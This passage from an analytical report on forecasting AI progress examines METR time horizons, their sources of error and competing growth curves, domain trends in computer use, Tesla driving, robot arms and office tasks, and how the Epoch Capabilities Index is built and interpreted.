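*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks in the original set took between one and four hours. The best models passed through this range in 2025, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 56 minutes in February to Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in November, while developers were working hard to improve their models at this kind of task. The post also argues that the method produces steady doubling almost automatically, because with a logistic curve each additional task solved lengthens the horizon by a similar proportion. This second argument is weaker, because the curve determines how much a solved task adds to the horizon but not how many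 months pass before a model solves it. METR's doubling time has in fact fallen from seven months to less than four.

METR's choice of new tasks could also bias the results. METR acknowledges in its list of limitations that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two. Tasks that will stay out of reach for longer are therefore likely to be scarce, even though a forecast is supposed to cover them.

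Very easy tasks can affect a long horizon as well. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures at easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. There were too few very long tasks to determine the shape of the curve at that end, and other reasonable curves shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

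A mistake in METR's curve fitting had also made all the curves slightly too shallow. When METR corrected it in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts by people are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, because tasks whose length was overestimated are more likely to be among them. When METR tried to correct for this, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about seven and a half hours. The method is rough, and for the best models METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

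ErnestScribbler made a correction in the opposite direction. METR leaves out failed attempts, but when someone gives up on a task after six hours, it shows that the task would have taken that person longer than six hours. Including failed attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. It is hard to say which correction is closer to the truth, so METR's horizons could be too long or too short.

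Errors like these affect the trend less, as ErnestScribbler's check showed. If the tasks in a set are unusually easy for their length, every model gets a longer horizon, but the trend line doesn't become steeper. For this reason, METR has more confidence in the trend than in the horizon of any one model. The trend also matters more for a forecast. If the current horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the latest pace. But if the doubling time is seven months instead of 3.6, models will need 18 months instead of nine to get from 27 hours to a one-month horizon.

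This reassurance applies only to errors that affect short and long tasks alike. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR's researchers consistently guess too high or too low for these tasks, they could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. The November 2026 set is more exposed to this problem than the earlier ones because many of its times are estimates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost over a million dollars.

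### Whether human time is a good measure of difficulty

Even if human times were measured perfectly, a task that takes people twice as long may not be much harder for a model. Fithian found that difficulty for models stays roughly flat for tasks between two and 30 minutes long. On the 228 tasks, the 2023 versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of an hour in February 2025. The leading models must have crossed most of that flat stretch in between, so part of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may come from using human time as the scale.

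This cannot fully explain the fast pace, which continued above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily again. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. Fithian's version of the horizons also predicts results left out of the fit better than METR's version does. Fithian recommends publishing plots of human time against difficulty for AI with every set of horizons, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

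*The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects more generally to using human time as a common unit for almost any model and task. Two tasks may both take a person four hours, one because it has a hundred easy steps and the other because it takes that long to have the right idea. There is no particular reason to expect them to be equally hard for a model.

Evidence is mixed on whether the time a task takes people predicts how often AI models succeed at it. On METR's own tasks, human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of freelance programming jobs with real prices, did not show the same pattern. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation between price and success, and METR does not know why.

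Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But their performance improved at a similar rate on both, so messiness appears to affect the horizon more than the doubling time.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. When METR tested models on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times but were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, which someone who knows the project might finish in less than half an hour. A five- to 18-fold difference in task length equals 2.3 to 4.2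 doublings, or eight to 15 months of progress at the latest pace.

The choice of whose time to count affects the doubling time if the ratio between two groups' times varies from task to task. This may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repairs to open-source software, where horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The times in SWE-bench Verified are estimates for people who know the code well. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate a contractor's time most on the easier tasks, which would make the trend too steep and may explain why the doubling time was about half as long.

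The length of a task also depends on what counts as a single task. A thousand one-hour maths problems would take one person a thousand hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task has to be work that is hard to divide, such as fixing a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. This rule prevents horizons from being inflated by bundling short tasks together, but it also makes long tasks harder to find.

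Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI can show how much better one model is than another. One more step on a benchmark might be a small improvement in ability or a huge one, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. If Lewis is right, a straight line on METR's chart does not show that AI is improving at a steady rate.

METR's claims are narrower than this criticism might suggest. In its list of limitations, METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double how much work can be automated, and that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. It defends only its estimate of how fast models are improving on software and research tasks. That is enough to forecast when models will complete software tasks that take people a month. Forecasting general AI also requires showing that a month-long horizon on these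 tasks is informative about performance on other work.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Growth that looks exponential can be the first part of an S-curve, which rises faster and faster until a turning point, then slows and levels off. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). On their fit, the turning point had already passed.

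Later results make it unlikely that growth had already passed its turning point by the start of 2026. In the standard S-curve, the ceiling is twice as high as the turning point. The longest horizon at that time was about five hours, so horizons would have leveled off at around ten hours or less. By November, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. The tasks had changed by then, but the new set seems, if anything, to give shorter horizons than the old one.

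An S-curve with a much higher ceiling is still possible. METR considers S-curves a poor choice because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down, and because small differences in the early data can lead to very different ceilings. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours and would double every 3.6 months if there were no limit. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the S-curve grows about 3% more slowly than the exponential at this point, and the doubling time is 3.7 months. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours, it grows only about 0.3% more slowly. METR's measurements are far too noisy to tell these cases apart, although they would have very different consequences. The noise is a good reason not to trust a fitted ceiling, but it also means that a good exponential fit so far is weak evidence that growth will stay exponential.

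METR compared several curves in its original paper. For models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper until it becomes infinite at a certain date. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* repeated the comparison with the 228 tasks, estimating task difficulty and model ability together. It found four reasonable growth curves that fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The post describes METR's analysis as good and its main result as correct, but argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. METR's own alternative curves changed those horizons by at most a factor of two.

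Time horizons could also start to grow faster than exponentially. A general AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. According to the list of limitations written for METR, this is a good argument that doubling times will eventually shrink, but there is little data on how quickly. In the AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, one setting controls how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. Changing that setting alone can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

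## How trends differ between kinds of task

Extending METR's software trend to general AI assumes that models are improving at other work at a similar pace. METR examined this assumption in July 2025, in the study where it acknowledged how narrow its own tasks were. Its researchers worked out time horizons from nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for leading models and some indication of how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new tests.

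### Time horizons from published scores

A few of the benchmarks have results for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups of tasks. For these, METR could fit its usual success curve, estimating both the horizon h and the steepness β. Others publish only a total score, which is not enough to estimate both. METR therefore set β to 0.6, roughly its average on METR's own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. It also corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

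If every task in a benchmark took people the same time t, and a model scored s, the horizon would be

h = t × 2^(ln(s/(1 − s))/β)

OSWorld is a benchmark of about 360 tasks in which a model operates a desktop computer. A typical task takes a person about two minutes, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper by XLANG Lab and collaborators that introduces a harder successor. OpenAI's Operator agent, from January 2025, scored 32.6% on the original, according to Steel.dev's public leaderboard, *OSWorld*. The natural logarithm of 0.326/0.674 is −0.73, and dividing by 0.6 gives −1.21. Two to the power of −1.21 is 0.43, so the horizon is 0.43 times two minutes, or 52 seconds.

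Assuming a value for β causes little error when the score is near 50%, but it can cause a lot when the score is far from that. A model that scores 86% on two-minute tasks has a horizon of more than two hours if β is 0.3, 16 minutes if β is 0.6, and six minutes if β is 1.2. On METR's tasks, estimates that assumed a value for β were usually within 25% of those from the full method. They were less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems where success falls much more steeply with length. On those problems, the assumption made the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini look far too long and the trend look too fast.

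The human times were rougher than in METR's main work. For MATH, a set of contest problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he assumed about 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR warns that the trends are fairly sensitive to such choices and that any single benchmark's result is noisy.

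### What the 2025 figures imply for each kind of task

Models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes on software, science questions and contest mathematics, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, where a model works through a screen or a web browser, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no clear slowdown in any family of tasks.

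If each family's trend continues in a straight line, the formula months = doubling time × log₂(167 hours / current horizon) gives the time models would take to reach a month-long horizon. The table uses rounded figures and counts months from July 2025.

| Family | Horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 minutes | 4 months | 6.6 | 2.2 years | Autumn 2027 |
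| Computer use | 2 minutes | 4 months | 12.3 | 4.1 years | Summer 2029 |
| Driving | 100 minutes | 20 months | 6.6 | 11.1 years | Summer 2036 |

The 100 minutes for driving is an assumption, chosen to match software so that only the pace differs. With equal starting points, a doubling time five times as long delays the date by almost nine years. Computer use starts at one-fiftieth of software's level, but this delays its date by less than two years, because a factor of 50 is only 5.6 doublings. When a forecaster adds a new family of tasks to the reference set, how fast models are improving at it therefore matters more than how good they are now.

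METR had very little data on task families where models were still weak, so it could not say whether models usually catch up in them or stagnate. It also noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. Benchmark developers may also prefer subjects in which they expect progress soon, which would make progress in the average family look faster than it is.

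### Computer use has kept pace without catching up

On the original OSWorld, models have overtaken people. The people in the original study completed 72.36% of the tasks. OSAgent was the first agent to beat this, with 76.26% in October 2025. A year later, the top score on Steel.dev was 86.1%, for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies results the OSWorld team has checked, had an agent at 90.2% in August 2026. The comparison with people is approximate because XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems in the benchmark in July 2025, after the human score was measured.

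The tasks are also very short, such as reopening the last browser tab or switching on a privacy setting. Epoch AI says a model that has saturated OSWorld can carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer.

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's rules, match receipts to bank charges, find an employee's details in an old report, and change the claim when a new email arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 20.6% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, though it scores 83.5% on the old benchmark.

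Longer tasks can explain most of this apparent collapse. If every task had the median length and β were 0.6, the old score would imply a horizon of about 13 minutes and the new one a horizon of about 20. The two benchmarks therefore give roughly similar estimates of the model's ability, although its score looks superhuman on one and poor on the other. The 20-minute estimate may be too high, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 finished only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163.

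In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of the failures examined involved clicking in the wrong place. Agents' main problems now are losing track of instructions, missing messages that arrive while they are working, and guessing instead of asking the user. They spend less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

Scores have risen since June. The highest full-completion rate that Steel.dev lists under the usual rules is 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which implies a horizon of about 40 minutes. That is 5.5 doublings from Operator's 52 seconds in somewhat less than two years, or one about every four months, so METR's 2025 trend has held up well. At this pace computer use would reach a month-long horizon in mid-2029, the same date as in the table above. But the software horizon has also grown. At up to 27 hours, it is still about 40 times as long, which puts the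 gap near the low end of METR's original range.

Changing the scoring rule can shift an estimated time horizon as much as several months of progress. An *OSWorld 2.0* task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% under this rule and 77.9% with partial credit, in a single run for which Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. A forecaster who treated both scores as success rates would get a horizon of 65 minutes from the first and almost seven hours from the second, a difference of 2.7 doublings.

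How much of the work an agent can do without using a graphical interface also matters. Agents' Last Exam, another collection of long professional tasks, lets agents write code and call other programs, and at its launch only 34% of its public tasks had graphical software as the main tool. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% on the current version. "Computer use" therefore has no sharp boundary as a category, and a benchmark that lets agents avoid the mouse will usually measure something closer to software work.

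### Driving depends on what counts as a failure

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software drives the car while a person supervises and takes over when necessary. Tesla owners record these takeovers, called disengagements, on a volunteer website. METR counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. It assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, which averages 40 if the car covers the same distance on each. If disengagements come at a constant rate, the car has a 50% chance of avoiding one for ln 2, or about 69%, of the average time between them.

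Fortune (2025) reported that critical disengagements, the kind that matter for safety, happened about every 340 miles in July 2025. That is 8.5 hours of driving, which gives a horizon of almost six hours. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, analysed the volunteers' data up to June 2026 and found about 1,950 miles between critical disengagements for version 14 of the software, or a horizon of 34 hours. The figure for the May 2025 version was 395 miles in the same data, so reliability rose nearly fivefold in about a year.

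Roth fitted a trend to six versions, giving the most weight to the newest, and found a doubling time of 0.97 years (about 12 months). This is slower than the change between the last two versions alone would suggest, but much faster than METR's 20 months. The data are sparse. Version 14.1 briefly appeared to drive 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, because a small group of early users had recorded very few disengagements. Of the volunteers' records for version 14, 76% contain no critical disengagement, so a few unlucky drives determine the average.

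At Roth's pace, Tesla's software would reach a month-long horizon in the second half of 2028, eight years before the date in the table. The difference comes partly from the faster doubling and partly from the real starting point, which was well above 100 minutes when measured by critical disengagements. But a month-long horizon is too low a threshold for driving without supervision, because it means a critical disengagement about every 9,600 miles. Roth estimates that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, removed its safety drivers when its cars averaged about 48,000 miles between critical disengagements, and expects Tesla to match this around 2031, with a 90% range of 2030 to 2033. That range looks too narrow, because by 2032 Roth's own prediction interval for reliability covers a factor of about 100, which is more than six years of progress at the fitted pace.

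If every intervention counts as a failure, the horizon falls from 34 hours to 26 minutes, based on The Next Web's average of about 25 miles between interventions. The two horizons are more than six doublings apart, or six years at Roth's pace, even though the software is much the same. A driver may consider it trivial to take over when the car is in the wrong lane, but a car with no driver would need another way to handle the problem.

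Driverless cars are a harder test. In July 2026, Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That claim covers only "notable" incidents. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) uses federal crash reports to count 24 crashes of driverless Teslas between May and September, nine of them by the end of July. In some of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, a remote operator was steering because the car had got stuck.

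Tesla's robotaxis probably had fewer crashes per mile over the summer, although Motorhead, who is critical of Tesla, argues that they are becoming less safe because crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September. The driverless fleet had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. If Tesla's July mileage figure counts the same cars, about four-fifths of that distance was driven after that figure, but only about two-thirds of the crashes happened after it. Crashes may still be far too frequent, since The Next Web puts the crash rate of the Austin robotaxis at about four times the human average.

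All these figures describe Tesla. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but left it out because the company does not publish the data needed. Waymo already runs about 3,000 robotaxis in cities it has mapped in advance. Machines can therefore already drive in such cities, but a forecast of when they will be able to drive on any road has to rely on Tesla's shorter and noisier record.

### Robot arms have improved too recently for a long trend

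General-purpose models have only recently become able to control robots directly. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on a pair of real robot arms. Each model received camera images, specified where each gripper should go, and received the result before its next move. It had 40 moves for each of six tasks, such as stacking bowls or putting the cap on a pen, and got partial credit for the stages it completed.

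Between July and October 2026, the record score doubled every 53.9 days. This is about twice as fast as the latest software trend, but the two rates are not comparable, because a time horizon can double indefinitely and a score cannot exceed 100%. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%, so the record can double only once more. If the trend continued, the record would reach 100% within two months of that result, which would show only that models could do these six tasks.

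Gemini 4 Argon's average of 48.4% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their attempts. But in 180 attempts at the bottle task, the best versions of all nine models stood one bottle upright only six times and never stood both up. The bottles were almost out of the arms' reach. If Gemini 4 Argon scored close to zero on this task, leaving it out would raise the model's average to about 58%.

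The limit of 40 moves also lowers the scores. Models seldom got stuck, and Leet and colleagues are almost certain that every model would finish more tasks with more moves. They cite another 2026 study in which GPT-6 Astra could also write programs to move the arms. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, though an attempt could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. In a third study, researchers stopped testing Astra on real arms after 33 attempts because its unsafe movements kept damaging the equipment.

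This evidence does not give a date for physical work, because Leet and colleagues did not time people on the tasks and so could not calculate a horizon, and METR's figure of about two minutes for making coffee is a single data point. Still, four months of results suggest that forecasters should not assume robotics will keep improving slowly just because it used to.

### When longer tasks are hardly harder

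A time horizon is not meaningful for some families of tasks. METR excluded a benchmark if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. When β is 0.25, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only 28%.

The accuracy of models on questions about videos depends only weakly on the video's length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos of under two minutes, and 67.4% for videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extrapolating this decline, METR estimated that the model would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This does not mean that it could do 16 hours of skilled work, because a question about a long film may concern just one or two scenes, so the number of steps needed to answer it does not grow with the film's length. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions and found that the length of the relevant scenes had little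 or no effect on accuracy.

Since price does not predict success on SWE-Lancer's freelance jobs either, METR recommends reporting the share of the money a model would earn. Science questions were a borderline case. Harder questions took experts longer and GPT-4 Turbo got them wrong more often, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well on long questions as on short ones.

The largest set of tasks with this property comes from ordinary office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT took tasks from O\*NET and kept the roughly 63% for which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. They used GPT-5 to turn these tasks into short written scenarios and collected responses from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the responses from 1 to 9,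 without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager could use the response without changes, and counted as success. By July 2026 the researchers had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

The models succeeded 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's software data. The table shows what these slopes mean for a model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks in both families.

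| Task length | Success on office tasks | Success on METR's software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

In METR's units, the slope for office tasks is about 0.08, far below the cut-off of 0.25. Horizons calculated despite this are implausible, because the curve for all 41 models reaches 50% success at about 100 hours and 80% at less than three seconds.

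Doubling times also become misleading when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, because a small rise in success then corresponds to an enormous increase in task length. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the leading models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which seems even faster than the trend for software tasks. With the steeper slope from METR's data, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the failure rate, which halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

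It is unclear why length matters so much less here. METR's shortest tasks don't seem to explain the difference, because removing them hardly changes the steep slope in its data. The workers only estimated how long tasks take, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as METR's. Subject matter cannot be the main reason either, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations is 0.29, close to the overall figure.

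The form of the tasks is a more likely explanation. Each scenario was about 150 words long and contained all the information needed, and the models could use at most 700 words to respond. They did not have to search through files, run anything or recover from an earlier mistake. A worker who says a task takes 20 hours may be thinking of those parts of the job. If so, the slope would probably be steeper for an agent that had to do the whole job, as it is on METR's tasks.

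The slope also varies between occupations. It is 0.39 in personal care and service. Legal work has the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, but shows no clear relation between task length and success. For occupations like legal work, forecasters have to extrapolate the success rate instead. Across all the office tasks, the success rate rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year at every length from five minutes to 24 hours.

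## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Forecasts that cover office work as well as software cannot rely on task length, because long office tasks are barely harder for models than short ones. A capability index avoids this problem by using only benchmark scores. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model one number on a common scale, even if some of the models have never been tested on the same benchmark.

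### How the index connects models with no test in common

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is the logistic function of α(C − D):

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is high, the tasks are all about equally hard, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. The score rises more gradually when α is low, because the tasks range from easy to hard. METR's success curve has the same shape, but here difficulty is estimated from the models' own scores, so the method doesn't require timing people on the tasks.

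Take three invented models and two benchmarks. Model Z is new, and nobody has run it on the easy benchmark.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model Z | not tested | 73% | 3 |

We can set the scale's zero and unit by giving the easy benchmark D = 0 and α = 1. For a model with score s on that benchmark, C is then ln(s/(1 − s)), which is 1 for X and 2 for Y. On the hard benchmark, the same logarithm is −2.9 for X and −1 for Y. It rises by about 2 for one unit of capability, so α is about 2. Y is therefore half a unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so D = 2.5. Z's score of 73% on the hard benchmark gives a logarithm of 1, which puts Z half a unit above the difficulty, at C = 3. The formula predicts that Z would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

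Z's estimated capability depends on the other two models' results. If X had scored 10% on the hard benchmark instead of 5%, α would be 1.2, D would be 2.8, and Z's estimated capability would be 3.6, even though Z's own score would be the same.

Epoch AI solves the same puzzle for all models at once by finding the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, fixes the zero and the unit of the scale. The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The researchers left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

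### The trend and how firmly it stands

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This is about the difference between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. To make the units easier to interpret, the paper relates them to METR's time horizons:

h = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where h is the horizon in minutes. For GPT-5 this gives three hours, which is between METR's two estimates for that model. For October 2028 the paper forecasts a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula produces that figure only if a week has 168 hours, so in full-time work it is about 17 months.

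Because the conversion is exponential, small changes in the trend greatly change the forecast horizon. The trend of 0.55 units a year is based on models released since 2023. When the researchers added the few earlier models for which they had scores, the trend fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast for October 2028 fell to about 3.8 units. The same formula converts this to a horizon of about 210 hours, which is little more than a month of full-time work and less than a tenth of the original forecast. The earlier data are sparse, and the researchers consider them less representative.

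Dropping benchmarks made much less difference. The researchers removed a random share of the benchmarks, refitted the index, and repeated this 100 times. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the trend, but weaker evidence that the trend would hold for other kinds of benchmarks, because the full set is heavy in mathematics and reasoning and a random selection from it usually is too.

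Another test checked for benchmark gaming. If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, models should look more capable on those than on others. The difference was 0.12 units, or less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. Using a different benchmark to set the scale also changed the results little.

The published index rescales the paper's original scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. One unit in the paper is about 24 points on the index, so the paper's trend of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points. This is close to the newer trend. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points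 a year.

Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is 6.5 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored within 1.5 points of the record, so the index did not establish which of the four was best.

The index has no maximum, and no score on it stands for general AI, so a forecaster has to convert its points into another measure. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index appeared. By that conversion, a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months.

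### What a single number hides

A single number per model is a fair summary only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. They generally do. Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median correlation of 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

These correlations probably overstate how closely the abilities are connected. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period correlate more strongly because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate among children aged four to sixteen because both increase with age, but a tall ten-year-old does not necessarily know more words than a short one.

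Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores that a single number misses. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum that explains the most of what is left. The first sum, or component, explained about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and similar in size, so it resembles a measure of general capability.

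The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models score high on it if they are good at simulated office work, using a computer and building factories in the game Factorio, but weak at questions about videos, visual physics and very difficult mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so it was named "Claudiness". Two models with the same overall index can therefore be good at quite different work.

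Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilic that found only one. It argues from this conflict that factor analysis needs a much more diverse set of tests than researchers have given language models. If that is right, the finding of one dominant factor is partly a result of which benchmarks people have built.

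A forecaster needs to know why one factor dominates. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so whatever raises it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but a rising index suggests that models are also improving at untested tasks in the deep world, while in the contingent world they improve only at what developers have chosen to work on.

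Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5's trouble with making coffee also supports that view. A benchmark of tasks that are truly unusual for language models would be a better test, but outsiders cannot tell which tasks are unusual because they do not know what the training data contained.

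### Why the index follows mathematics and coding

Epoch AI fits the index to every score, so a field with many benchmarks and many tested models has more influence on the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, which roughly doubles its weight even though the questions are the same.

Mathematics and programming weigh heavily in the index. Epoch AI itself ran five of the 38 benchmarks in the paper, and these tend to have results for many of the same models. Three cover mathematics, one programming and one science. Of the twelve benchmarks that make up most of the first principal component, seven test programming or mathematics. None of the 38 involves handling physical objects. The paper acknowledges that its set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

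Suppose that models improve by 20 points a year at mathematics and coding and by 5 points a year at everything else. If three-quarters of the scores come from mathematics and coding, the index rises by roughly 16 points a year. If only one-quarter do, it rises by roughly 9. A forecaster waiting for another 30 points would expect them in less than two years with the first set and in almost three and a half with the second. (The real index is not a simple average, because some benchmarks separate models better than others.)

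Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scales each one to the general index, so a mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Because of this scaling, the indices do not show which field is advancing fastest. A forecaster interested in another kind of work can give more weight to the benchmarks closest to it, if enough models have been tested on them.

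### Whether progress has accelerated

If progress is speeding up, extending a straight line through past results gives a date that is too late. To measure an acceleration, forecasters usually divide the recent slope of an index by the earlier one. This ratio makes sense only if a point stands for the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale, which Epoch AI says is true in theory.

Lewis's objection to METR's chart applies here too. The size of a point depends on the modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The researchers' own checks give this objection some support. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted missing scores about as well as the logistic curve, so the scores alone are not enough to determine which scale is right. The index also shows a much larger improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (1.0 unit)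 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (0.6), though the later improvement impressed many users less.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that growth in its index sped up in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. However, the same method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test on four measures. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted results over the next six months. They then added more data and repeated the check.

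| Measure | Acceleration? |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Yes |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index of results on WeirdML V2 | No |

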